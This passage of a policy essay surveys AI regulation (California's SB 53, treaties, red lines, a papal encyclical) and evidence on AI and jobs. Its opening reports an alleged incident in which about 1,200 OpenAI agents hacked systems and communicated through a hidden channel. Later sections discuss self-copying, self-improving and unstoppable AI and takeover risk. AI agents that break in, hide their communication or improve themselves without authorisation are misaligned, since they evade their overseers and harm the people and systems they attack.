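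SB 53 might not have required OpenAI to report the hack, because no deaths or injuries have been reported and the damage seems to have been far below $1 billion. OpenAI might still have had to report it as deception by a model, since LASST alleges that about 1,200 agents communicated through a hidden channel. The state would then have to show that the agents used the channel to deceive OpenAI and that this materially raised the risk of catastrophe. A better law would require developers to report any unauthorised break-in by a frontier model, whether or not anyone was hurt.

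OpenAI complained that the state had singled it out over a problem faced by "every major AI lab", according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). That is a fair complaint about enforcement, but it doesn't excuse misleading the public if OpenAI did so. Four advocacy groups have taken a broader approach. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, and uses their leaders' warnings about AI as evidence that they knowingly endanger the public. A judge may hesitate to restrain most of an industry in one order, and may leave the question to the legislature.

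By early December 2026 no court appeared to have ruled on the merits of any of these three cases.

### Washington and the states

SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law overrides it, so Congress could make it irrelevant. It also doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency.

Attempts to override state AI laws have failed so far. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill a ten-year ban on enforcing such laws. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the task force must persuade judges that a law is unconstitutional or conflicts with a federal one. A 2023 Supreme Court ruling made it harder to argue that California burdens trade between states. The Court let the state ban the sale of pork from cruelly confined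 pigs, even though most producers were elsewhere.

There is a reasonable case for one national law, because developers offer the same model across the country and fifty different sets of tests and deadlines would waste money that could go into safety. This is less of a problem for frontier models at present, because New York's duties are so similar to California's that a company can probably use one framework for both. Duball notes that most state bills deal with narrower subjects, such as chatbots and automated decisions. Overriding state laws before Congress passes a replacement would leave developers with few duties specific to frontier models.

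The federal measures so far are mostly voluntary. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026), an executive order of 2 June 2026 called for a classified process to decide which models count as frontier models and a voluntary framework for their developers. On 29 September, the day of the White House accord, one senator's objection stopped a bill that would have made safety reviews compulsory. Its supporters had tried to pass it by unanimous consent, which avoids a debate and a recorded vote but fails if any senator objects. They can still use the ordinary procedure, but they would need time on the Senate's calendar and usually 60 of 100 votes to end debate.

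SB 53 already lets the Office of Emergency Services accept a federal incident-reporting standard that is at least as strict as California's. A developer may then choose to follow that standard instead, but breaking it also breaks California law. Even voluntary federal guidance could therefore become compulsory for any developer that chose it.

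## Treaties on AI and the call for international prohibitions

California and the European Union can fine developers that do business within their borders, but they have little power over a laboratory that stays outside both. Governments can close that gap only through agreements with one another. A treaty makes such an agreement legally binding on states, but it normally binds companies only through the laws each state passes to carry it out.

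### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 countries, separate from the European Union. It opened its Framework Convention on AI for signature on 5 September 2024, after negotiations that included the United States, Canada and Japan. The convention (Council of Europe, 2024) sets out seven principles: human dignity and autonomy, transparency and oversight, accountability, equality, privacy, reliability, and safe innovation. Voluntary codes contain much the same principles, but states that join the convention have a legal duty to act on them.

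A welfare office might use AI to cut a disabled woman's benefit. If the system could significantly affect her human rights, the convention requires her government to make sure that she can learn enough to contest the decision and can complain to an authority. American credit law gives a refused borrower something similar, but with a 30-day deadline. The convention sets no deadlines, and it requires remedies only to the extent that a state's other international obligations already do.

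Governments must also have measures to identify, monitor and reduce the risks of AI systems, including tests before first use "where appropriate". If a government considers a use of AI incompatible with human rights, it must assess whether to ban or suspend that use. A government could therefore consider a ban on face recognition by the police, decide against it, and still comply.

States may have to change little to comply with the convention, according to an explanatory report from the Council of Europe (2024). The convention creates no new human rights, and states can meet its duties through existing laws or measures that are not legally binding. A country with decent laws on privacy and discrimination might ratify it without passing new ones.

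The convention's weakest point is its treatment of private companies, which build most frontier models. A state must apply the convention to public bodies and to companies acting for them. For all other companies, it can apply the same principles or take "other appropriate measures", and it can change this choice at any time. According to Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, a Dutch government record of the treaty, Norway chose to apply the principles and Ukraine chose other measures. The EU will apply the principles through the AI Act. A tenant rejected by a private landlord's software could have much clearer rights in Norway than in Ukraine. The Council's parliamentary assembly regretted that the treaty "does not cover to an equal extent public and private actors", according to CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty, but Concerns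 Remain*.

The convention does not cover national defence, and states need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, although other international law still governs those activities. It would therefore secure neither of the limits Anthropic defended against the Pentagon, on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Research on unreleased systems is also exempt unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. It is debatable whether OpenAI's runaway hacking test would be exempt.

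Each state must give an independent domestic body the power and resources to check compliance, and must report to a conference of the parties within two years of joining and periodically after that. The conference can make recommendations and help settle disputes, but it cannot impose fines, and a state can leave on about three months' notice. People in the Council's member countries still have a stronger remedy under an older treaty, the European Convention on Human Rights. If a government's use of AI violates that convention, the court in Strasbourg can order the government to pay compensation.

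None of the new convention's duties applied yet in late October 2026. It had 21 signatories, but only the EU had ratified it, in May. The convention enters into force three to four months after it has five ratifications, including at least three from members of the Council of Europe. If the last required ratification came on 10 December 2026, the convention would enter into force on 1 April 2027.

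### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

The convention leaves each government to decide what to forbid. In September 2025 more than 200 scientists, politicians and other public figures asked for a stricter international agreement on what AI must never do or be used for. Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner, announced their Global Call for AI Red Lines at the United Nations. The signatories wanted governments to agree on the prohibitions by the end of 2026, with "robust enforcement mechanisms".

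The organisers gave examples of possible prohibitions and left the final list to governments. The first four examples below restrict how people use AI, and the others mainly concern what a system can do.

| Possible prohibition | How far governments have come |
|---|---|
| Letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons | Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control, but signed no treaty |
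| Lethal autonomous weapons | Talks will continue until 2028 |
| Social scoring and mass surveillance | The EU bans some forms of both |
| AI that passes itself off as a person | The EU requires disclosure, and the Council of Europe convention encourages it |
| AI that helps people build weapons of mass destruction | Older treaties ban biological and chemical weapons, but have no rules on testing AI |
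| Releasing AI agents that could disrupt critical infrastructure | Many countries punish hacking, but no treaty covers the release of such agents |
| AI that copies or improves itself without human permission | No agreement |
| AI that people cannot shut down immediately | The EU will require a means of stopping high-risk systems from December 2027 |

With less than four weeks of 2026 left, governments have not reached the agreement the signatories wanted. Most existing rules are regional or older than the call. A government can keep the promise about nuclear weapons by giving orders to its own officers, but to keep a promise about self-copying AI, it would need to know what a model can do before anyone releases it, and current tests often can't show that.

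### The vote that nobody could hold

Autonomous weapons were the best test of whether states would accept a specific prohibition. Diplomats had discussed them for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted negotiations on binding rules to begin by 2026, and Pope Leo XIV had also called for limits. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed starting those negotiations at the treaty's review conference in Geneva in November.

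The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that favoured a binding instrument on autonomous weapons or were open to negotiating one, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). But the conference decides by consensus, so one country can block a proposal. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law on the conduct of war already covered these weapons.

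Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text was weakened on the final night of talks. The promised "protocol", a binding addition to the treaty, became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning, delegates were considering a proposal to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both wordings. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the mention of prohibitions was gone. Løvold's publisher, Lex International, campaigns for a treaty, but Jurist and the Associated Press report the same result.

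Experts will draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide whether it is binding only after that. The conference's Swiss president called this a "significant step forward", while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. The Red Cross's assessment is more convincing, because Russia or the United States can use the same veto again in 2028.

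Governments that refuse to ban a weapon might still accept other red lines, because they fear giving up a military advantage far more than having to label chatbots. The majority could also write its own treaty elsewhere, as countries frustrated by the same consensus rule did for landmines in 1997 and cluster bombs in 2008. But the United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty, and in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states gave notice that they were leaving the landmine ban because of the threat from Russia.

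### Britain's plan for the G20

Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, wants to seek a global deal on AI through a different forum, the G20, which Britain will lead in 2027. The G20 is a group of large economies that includes the United States, China and Russia. In September 2026 Burnham said that governments, not technology companies, must take the biggest decisions about AI (Koopman (2026), in *UK to champion global AI rulebook during G20 presidency*). Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, reports that he presented Britain as an honest broker.

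On 30 November, UK Prime Minister Burnham warned that AI could become harder for people to control and said that self-improving AI "has come a lot closer in recent months" (CNA, *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). His proposed Manchester Compact would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks (EconoTimes, *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center*, 2026).

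The G20 has the right members, but it works by consensus and its declarations are political promises. A compact would therefore be only morally binding unless governments then wrote it into a treaty or their own laws. The Greek news site Enikos, relaying a report by Politico, describes American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a very tight timetable.

Incident reporting looks like the easiest part to turn into law. California and the EU already require it, with different deadlines, so governments could agree on one deadline and one form, and share reports of serious incidents.

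Britain also plans to seek this agreement before passing a dedicated AI law, despite pressure from Parliament (Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026)). Waiting avoids a law that an agreement might soon make outdated. But other governments may wonder why they should accept duties that Britain has not yet imposed on its own developers. Britain could begin by ratifying the Council of Europe convention, which it signed the day it opened for signature.

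### What makes a treaty enforceable

No world government exists to fine a country that breaks a treaty, so states have to enforce treaties against each other. Four things make this possible.

Treaties on AI need rules whose violation other countries can detect. The New START treaty limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, a number that inspectors could check against missiles in silos. They could not have checked compliance with a treaty that only required a "responsible" number.

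Treaties also need inspection. New START allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year of the other's bases. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme after joining it.

When inspectors find a breach, somebody must respond. The International Atomic Energy Agency can report a country's nuclear violations to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions. But the United States and China, the two leading countries in AI, can each veto any sanctions against themselves.

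Finally, rivals need a reason to join. The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, restricted trade in those chemicals with countries that had not joined. Those countries lost suppliers and customers, and in time every member of the United Nations joined.

### A ban on AI that improves itself

The red line on self-improvement is close to Burnham's worry, and it shows how much drafting a prohibition needs before it can be enforced. The Global Call's wording would forbid AI systems that can significantly improve themselves without explicit human authorisation. An inspector could not observe a breach, because an engineer who approves a thousand AI-written changes without reading them has arguably authorised every one.

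Compliance would be easier to observe if the rule covered computing sites. States could declare every site with more than 10,000 advanced AI chips and forbid large training runs there unless a named person had approved a written plan that inspectors could read. A typical 2024 chip performs about 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second. A site with 100,000 of them would take about 29 days to reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the threshold in California's law, and would draw roughly 140 megawatts, as much as a small city. Satellites can spot a site that large. A site with 10,000 chips would need most of a year for the same run but would be far easier to hide.

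Satellite images can't show what the chips are doing, so inspectors would have to compare the site's records with the approved plan. Governments will worry that inspectors are spies, since a frontier model's weights are worth stealing. Chips could record how much training they do without revealing the model, but each side would have to trust that the other had not tampered with the chips.

The inspectors must also be quick. Under the detection formula in *Agreements Have a Clock*, they need about one finding every eleven weeks to have a 90 percent chance of catching a six-month secret project in time. If better algorithms cut the project to three months, the same rate of findings would give them only a 68 percent chance.

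If a country broke a ban on self-improving AI, cutting off its supply of chips would be better than the usual response to a serious treaty breach, which is to stop complying too. That would mean two countries building self-improving AI instead of one. A few governments acting together could cut off the supply, because a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines needed to produce the most advanced chips. The threat would work against most countries, less well against China, which is building its own supply, and hardly at all against the United States, whose cooperation it would require.

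Whether rivals would join depends largely on how dangerous they think self-improving AI is. In the two-company example, each company gained 1 by dropping its limit, whatever the other did. Suppose the two players are countries, and that each one that breaks the ban adds a probability *q* of a takeover that costs both of them 30. Breaking the ban then pays only if

30 × *q* < 1

or *q* is below about 3.3 percent. Leaders who put the risk at 5 percent would keep the ban even without inspectors. Leaders who put it at 1 percent would break it unless they expected a penalty of more than 0.7. The numbers are invented, but they suggest that convincing evidence of the danger could do as much for a treaty as tougher inspections.

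### Wide membership or strict duties

Supporters of universal rules argue that a developer can avoid a national law by moving abroad. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill in the US Congress, would apply only in the United States. A company can copy a model's weights abroad in hours and hire engineers there within weeks. Chips and power stations take much longer to move, which gives governments some time, but several countries would welcome them.

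The argument for international prohibitions is stronger for some dangers than for others. A hiring tool that discriminates harms people where employers use it, so the EU can protect applicants in Europe wherever the developer is based. A model that escapes its developers' control could do damage everywhere, including in countries that banned it.

One objection is that the more countries a treaty must satisfy, the less it will require of them. The clearest evidence comes from the Geneva talks. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) notes that consensus among 128 countries was likely to produce only minimal terms that all could accept. The Council of Europe convention also fits this pattern, since the United States pushed during the talks to limit it to public bodies, and the final text let each state choose how to deal with private companies.

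An AI treaty does not need every country to join at the start. Only a few countries can currently train a frontier model or supply the chips for one. They could agree on strict duties, refuse to sell advanced chips to countries that stayed out, and let others join later on the same terms. The Montreal Protocol grew in roughly this way from about two dozen signatories. Its members had an easier task, because chemical companies could sell substitutes for the banned products, while more capable AI models have no substitute.

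The G20 took a similar approach to tax in 2021, when its leaders endorsed a minimum corporate rate of 15 percent. If one country taxes a multinational's profits at less than that, others that have adopted the rules can collect the difference, so the company gains little by moving. An AI agreement could copy this by closing members' markets to any model trained in breach of the rules, wherever the training took place. But in 2025 the United States threatened retaliatory taxes, and the other G7 members agreed to exempt American multinationals. The United States could make a similar threat to protect its AI developers.

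## Pope Leo XIV's encyclical and job loss as an ethical question

Pope Leo XIV addressed both governments and companies in *Magnifica humanitas*, an encyclical (a formal letter of papal teaching) published in May 2026. Unlike a treaty on AI, which can bind the governments that sign it, the encyclical has only moral force, and a developer that ignores it faces no sanction. Leo treats work and human control of AI as parts of the wider question of ethics.

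### Why good values are not enough

In paragraphs 102 to 111, Leo rejects the idea that AI is morally neutral. He has a point. The developer of a hiring tool, for example, decides what it should predict before any employer uses it. If it predicts who will stay longest, it may mark down people likely to need time off for children. If it predicts whom managers will rate highly, it will repeat the managers' prejudices. The developer makes the moral choice, not the software, so there is good reason to place duties on developers as well as on users.

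Leo also argues that ethics "in the abstract" is not enough without law and oversight. The history of voluntary codes mostly supports him. Google deleted its weapons pledge without penalty, and the ACM code had no significant effect on developers' decisions in the 2018 experiment.

Leo's less familiar argument is that aligning AI with human values is not enough if a few people choose the values. If one company's model tutored children, screened job applicants and answered benefit claims for 100 million people exactly as the company's leaders intended, it would be perfectly aligned, but those people would have no say in what it taught or whom it favoured. His argument raises the question of who controls AI developers, whereas takeover researchers study whether developers can control their models.

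Handing the choice to a government may still leave it to a few officials. In the Pentagon dispute, Hegseth demanded "all lawful uses" in place of Anthropic's two limits. A code could take the more modest step of requiring a developer to publish the values it trains into a model, consult outsiders before changing them, and give written reasons when it rejects their advice.

### Work in Catholic teaching

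Leo discusses work in chapter four. He had signalled his interest soon after his election in May 2025, when he said he had taken his name partly from Leo XIII, who wrote about the industrial revolution in *Rerum novarum* (1891). He called AI another industrial revolution. Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, said the encyclical "could have been a document written by the trade union movement" (O’Connell (2026), in *AFL-CIO president*).

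The resemblance is unsurprising because popes have made demands of employers and states for 135 years. Leo XIII defended workers' associations and held that a wage must be enough to live on, even if a desperate worker would accept less. In *Laborem exercens* (1981), John Paul II argued that work exists for the sake of people and that labour takes priority over capital. He wanted employers to pay enough to support a family and favoured giving workers a share in ownership, management or profits. He also thought states should plan against unemployment and support people who can't find a job. Francis added in *Laudato si'* (2015) that giving money to the poor should be a temporary measure, because the aim is a dignified life through work.

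The Vatican's 2025 note on AI, *Antiqua et nova*, also warned that AI can strip workers of skills and subject them to automated surveillance. On this view, an employer's use of AI can wrong workers even if they keep their jobs.

Suppose an insurer replaces 200 claims clerks with AI agents and saves $12 million a year. Catholic teaching doesn't forbid this, but it requires more of the insurer than obeying employment law and paying the minimum severance. The insurer would have to consider whether the clerks could do other work, whether the staff should share in the savings, and whether the remaining jobs are fit for a person to do. The teaching gives no figure for a fair share, so an inspector would find compliance as hard to check as with most AI codes.

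### Which arguments need religious premises

John Paul II believed that people share in God's creative activity when they work. If he was right, a clerk who loses her job and lives contentedly on generous cash payments has still lost something important. Readers who don't believe in a creator have much less reason to agree. The popes' claim that the earth's goods are meant for everyone also rests on what God intended, although some secular philosophers reach similar conclusions about natural resources.

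Other arguments don't depend on religion. In 1993, Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan used records from Pennsylvania to show that losing a job can do lasting damage. Long-serving workers who lost their jobs at struggling firms were still earning about 25 percent less than expected some five years later. An atheist who distrusts concentrated power would share Leo's worry about a few people choosing an AI system's values.

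There is also a secular case for sharing the gains. If the insurer trained its AI agents on ten years of the clerks' case notes, the clerks helped make the product that replaced them, though they were paid for handling claims and nobody had asked them to train it.

Dignity is harder to classify. Christians ground it in the belief that God made people in his image, while Immanuel Kant grounded it in their capacity to reason and concluded that nobody should treat a person merely as a means. By Kant's standard, an employer would wrong the clerks by lying to them about its plans, but they wouldn't clearly have a right to keep their jobs if it was honest and treated them fairly.

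### What employment records show

The evidence so far suggests that AI is causing a narrower problem than mass unemployment, one that mainly affects people looking for their first office job. If AI were already causing mass unemployment, it would be hard to justify giving jobs a low priority.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, studied records from ADP, a large American payroll company. They ranked occupations by their exposure to AI, roughly the share of tasks that a language model could help with. After allowing for shocks to individual firms, they found a 16 percent relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the exposed occupations. Employment among experienced workers was stable.

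The August 2026 update by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) uses a simpler measure and follows between 3.5 and 5 million workers a month up to June 2026. By then, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds had fallen about 11 percent since November 2022 in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and risen about 10 percent in the rest. Employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81), compared with a gap of 15 percent in July 2025. Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more, and the declines were concentrated where people used AI to automate tasks rather than to assist with them. Total employment in the sample rose by about 6 percent.

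The researchers acknowledge that these figures don't prove AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they account for the education each occupation requires, and it is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys. Some of it also appeared before ChatGPT. Higher interest rates are a rival explanation, but Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen argued in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026) that they don't explain well why entry-level hiring fell so disproportionately. The gap has also kept growing long after rates peaked.

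Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) found that two years after ChatGPT's launch, chatbots had almost no average effect on earnings or hours in Denmark, and they could rule out effects above 2 percent. Their study, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, first circulated in 2025 as *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*. Its second survey, in late 2024, covered 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces, in 11 occupations that included accountants, software developers and customer support staff. The researchers linked the answers to official records and compared chatbot users with similar non-users, before and after the technology arrived.

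The Danish study is a serious challenge to the idea that AI caused the American decline. Early-career employment in exposed occupations fell in Denmark too, but workplaces that encouraged chatbot use didn't cut these jobs more than other workplaces did. However, comparing workplaces would miss a change that affected all of them, such as employers everywhere putting off hiring juniors because they expected AI to do the work soon. The records also end in December 2024, and AI models have become far more capable since.

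*How Does AI Change Labor Demand?* (Chandar and Klein Teeselink, 2026), a larger study, suggests another explanation for some of the pattern. It used 1.25 billion job advertisements and 154 million employment records from 41 countries. When a multinational adopted AI, juniors came to make up a smaller share of staff at its foreign branches than at comparable branches, mainly because its branches hired more senior people. For example, if a branch with 40 juniors and 60 seniors adds ten seniors, its junior share falls from 40 to 36 percent, although no junior has lost a job. This is much less alarming than mass dismissals, but new graduates who apply may still not be hired.

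Oreopoulos, von Wachter and Heisz (2012) found that Canadians who graduated in a typical recession initially earned about 9 percent less and took around ten years to catch up.

Statistics for the whole American economy are harder to interpret. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, report an estimate that the country has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic growth would predict. The researchers behind the estimate warned that interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the shortfall. In October, the Yale Budget Lab found no clear link between AI use and employment (EconoTimes, *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear*, 2026). In August, Goldman Sachs analysts described AI's effect on employment as limited to a narrow set of industries and workers (Wilkins, *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human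 Jobs*, 2026).

Employers blamed AI for 142,393 announced job cuts in the first eleven months of 2026, more than two and a half times as many as in the same period of 2025 (Giella 2026, *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*). That was 21 percent of the cuts counted by Challenger, Gray and Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs. But American employers lay off or dismiss roughly 1.7 million people in an ordinary month, so the total is less than 1 percent of all such losses. The count is also unreliable and could be too high or too low, because a company with falling sales may prefer to tell investors that it is adopting AI, and one that fears bad publicity may describe cuts caused by AI as a restructuring.

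### Call centres

Call centres provide some of the clearest evidence of a decline in jobs. Their worldwide headcount is 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak, according to Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026). Headcount was lower than a year earlier in each of the latest eight quarterly readings, but in none of the previous 62, which go back to 2009. In middle-income countries, call centres grew alongside other office work until ChatGPT appeared, then fell behind. The timing fits well with AI being the cause, but other causes are possible.

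Only 10.8 percent of the workers who change jobs move into technical support, customer success, or software and data, where median pay is 7 to 13 percent higher. Half of them move to other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less money.

The Philippines is an important exception. The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) reports that the country's outsourcing industry employed about 1.9 million people in 2025 and was still growing. The industry does more than answer telephones, so it can grow while call centres shrink worldwide. Work may also be moving there from richer countries, where Revelio Labs found that the decline began.

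### Three positions on job loss

Some people regard job loss as the most urgent harm from AI because it could affect the most people. Most adults depend on a wage, while fewer will face a wrongful arrest based on face recognition. In a March 2026 poll cited in TechEquity's *AI & Jobs*, 70 percent of Americans expected AI to reduce job opportunities, up from 56 percent a year earlier. Dario Amodei has warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within five years.

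If American unemployment rose by six percentage points, about ten million more people would be out of work. A one-in-ten chance of that is an expected loss of a million jobs, seven times the number of job cuts that employers attributed to AI in 2026. This is a good reason to prepare early but a weaker reason to put jobs ahead of present harms, because someone who has just lost disability benefits to a faulty system needs help now, and the rules that would provide it often cost less than a programme for ten million people.

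Others accept that job loss matters but consider it a question of taxes, unemployment insurance and training, which a developers' code cannot provide. GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI’s Labor Market Impacts* counts six bills introduced in the US Congress in the year to March 2026 that explicitly address the problem, mainly by collecting data and supporting training. Irwin and Brown report that Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents, would go further and use revenue from AI's productivity gains to create jobs in care, education and public services, because he thinks full employment gives workers choices and bargaining power that cash payments don't.

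This position is right about the biggest remedies, but the usual ones are poorly suited to the job losses in the evidence. American unemployment insurance generally pays people who have recently earned a wage, so a graduate who can't find a job gets nothing. Training helps little if the better jobs have few openings for former call centre staff. And if an American model replaces workers in Manila, much of the tax on its profits will go to governments that have no obligation to those workers. Developers could not fix all this, but they know what a new model can do before anyone else does.

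The third position, the closest to Leo's, is that job loss is itself an ethical question about dignity and fair shares. Imagine two insurers that each replace 200 clerks and save $12 million a year. One tells the clerks on their last day and keeps all the savings. The other gives six months' notice, finds new posts for half of them and spends $3 million a year on pay and retraining. Most people would think the second insurer had behaved better, even if it had found no new posts and both had caused the same unemployment.

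That is a strong reason to include work in an ethical code. It also means, as the Stanford Encyclopedia's treatment of employment suggested, that ranking "ethics" above "jobs" is partly a confusion. But a parliament with time for one bill must still choose between, say, testing hiring tools for bias and requiring employers to give notice of layoffs. On present evidence, the case for testing hiring tools is stronger, since an applicant can suffer discrimination in any economy. Falling entry-level hiring does justify some action on jobs now, though.

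### Is there a fixed amount of work?

Many economists think that fears of mass unemployment rest on the "lump of labour" fallacy, the belief that the amount of work is fixed, so every task a machine takes over leaves less for people. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* recounts that in 1589 Queen Elizabeth I refused a patent for a knitting machine because she feared it would reduce her subjects to begging. Later machines destroyed many jobs, but people found others.

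One reason is that cheaper goods attract more buyers. Suppose AI multiplies each worker's output by *a*, and the price falls in proportion. If demand has a constant elasticity *e*, roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1 percent, employment in the industry changes by a factor of

*a*<sup>*e* − 1</sup>

If AI doubles output per worker and *e* is 1.5, employment grows by about 41 percent. If *e* is 0.5, it shrinks by about 29 percent. Some of the money customers save will then create jobs in other industries.

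There is evidence of this effect. According to Fortune (2026), an early AI translation feature on eBay raised international exports by 17.5 percent. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, thinks AI may now similarly make it easier to hire people across borders, which would fit the growth in the Philippines.

Jobs also survive because they combine many tasks. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better within five years, or perhaps ten. AI has become common in medical imaging, but radiologists are now in short supply. Besides reading scans, they check patients' histories, decide what is urgent and are responsible for the result.

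The best reply is that AI may do the new work too. Knitting machines could not keep books, so displaced knitters could move to work that machines couldn't do. Suppose cheaper customer service triples the demand for it, but AI handles 80 percent of the larger total. People would then do 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 times as much of this work as before. Demand would have to grow fivefold to keep them all employed.

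At Danish workplaces that promoted chatbots, about 17 percent of users had taken on entirely new tasks because of the chatbots, such as drafting content or checking AI's output, but a better model could do much of that work too.

An economist might rightly answer that people would still have work even if AI were better at everything, because computing power is limited and AI would concentrate on the most valuable tasks. But that work wouldn't necessarily pay a decent wage. If an AI agent can do an hour of bookkeeping for $2, few employers will pay a person much more for the same result. So although automation need not cause unemployment, as the lump of labour objection holds, sufficiently general AI could still push many people's wages below what they need to live on.

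### What a developers' code could require

Employers usually decide on layoffs, while AI developers only sell the tools. A code for developers should therefore focus on what they control, including a model's design, its release date and the records of how customers use it.

First, a developer could forecast a model's effects on employment before release. It could test the model on the main tasks of the fifty largest occupations, publish the share the model completed, and estimate how employment in each occupation would change within a year. Hinton's mistake shows how unreliable such estimates are, so the developer should have to publish the actual figures beside its forecast a year later. Some of the data already exists, such as Anthropic's published records of the tasks people give to Claude, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues used. TechEquity warns that AI companies' data is insufficient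 on its own, so outside researchers would need access to check it.

The closest American bill, the *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025), would track AI's effects on jobs after they occur. Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced it in the Senate in November 2025, and it went to a committee. Major companies and federal agencies would have to report AI-related layoffs and other job effects to the Department of Labor every quarter, according to Senator Warner's office (2025). GovAI questions whether anyone can reliably attribute a layoff to AI.

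Laws on layoff notice have gone further. Giella reports that three US states require companies to disclose AI's role in layoffs. Governor Newsom signed California's new protections for workers on 30 September 2026 (ABC News, *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs laws to protect workers from AI risks*, 2026). The California Federation of Labor Unions (2026) had sponsored several of the bills. From 1 January 2027, employers making mass layoffs must tell the state if AI or automation is the reason. Amendment's bill tracker, *SB951 California*, summarises the terms as 60 days' notice to the workers, the state employment department, local workforce boards and local governments.

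KQED's *California Will Soon Require Employers to State It Plainly* raises doubt about whether employers will admit that AI caused layoffs. A company can call the layoffs a reorganisation, and an inspector would struggle to disprove that. It would be better to ask employers for facts, such as whether they bought software in the past year to do the dismissed workers' tasks, and what share of those tasks it now handles. Layoff notices also miss the main pattern in the Stanford data, that firms are not hiring young people in the first place, so large employers could also report their entry-level hires each year.

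A companion law in California bans companies from relying on AI to fire workers (Dent 2026, *California's new law bans companies from relying on AI to fire workers*). The law protects people from an unfair decision by software, but a manager can still replace a whole department with AI.

A developer could also give notice, for example by warning labour ministries 90 days before it sells a product designed to replace a particular kind of worker. Competitors might learn something from the warning, but companies often advertise such products months ahead anyway.

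EU law already requires employers planning collective redundancies to consult workers' representatives in good time, with a view to reaching an agreement. From December 2027, the AI Act will also require employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. Neither rule covers the developer, who may have settled the design years earlier. A code could require developers to meet unions from the affected occupation while the design can still change. This might make a difference, because Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment was flat or rising where AI mainly complemented workers.

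The hardest duty to write is a fair share of the gains. France has required larger companies to share profits since 1967, and the rule now covers most firms with at least 50 employees. By law, the pool for workers is at least

½ × (*B* − 0.05 × *C*) × *S* / *V*

where *B* is profit after tax, *C* is the owners' capital, *S* is wages and *V* is the value the company adds to what it buys. Take a company with 2,000 staff, €120 million in wages, €100 million in profit, €400 million in capital and €300 million in value added. The pool is €16 million, or €8,000 each. If AI replaces half the staff and the saved wages become profit taxed at 25 percent, profit rises to €145 million, but the pool falls to €12.5 million. The remaining workers get €12,500 each, and the thousand who left get nothing.

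The formula shrinks the pool because it multiplies profit by labour's share of value added, which automation reduces. A rule written for AI could fix labour's share at its pre-automation level and include dismissed workers for, say, three years. In the example, the pool would then be €25 million, or €12,500 for each of the 2,000 people.

Developers could also pay a share of their revenue from products sold to replace staff, perhaps 2 percent, into a fund for the affected occupation. A legislature would have to impose this duty, because a developer that paid alone would be at a disadvantage, and rivals that agreed on a common charge could face an antitrust claim.

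## The dispute over present harms and takeover

Pope Leo XIV treated work and human control of AI as parts of one ethical question. Many researchers and campaigners instead think present harms and takeover compete for attention and money. They have argued about this since at least 2016, and the argument became much more public in 2023.

### Three statements from 2023

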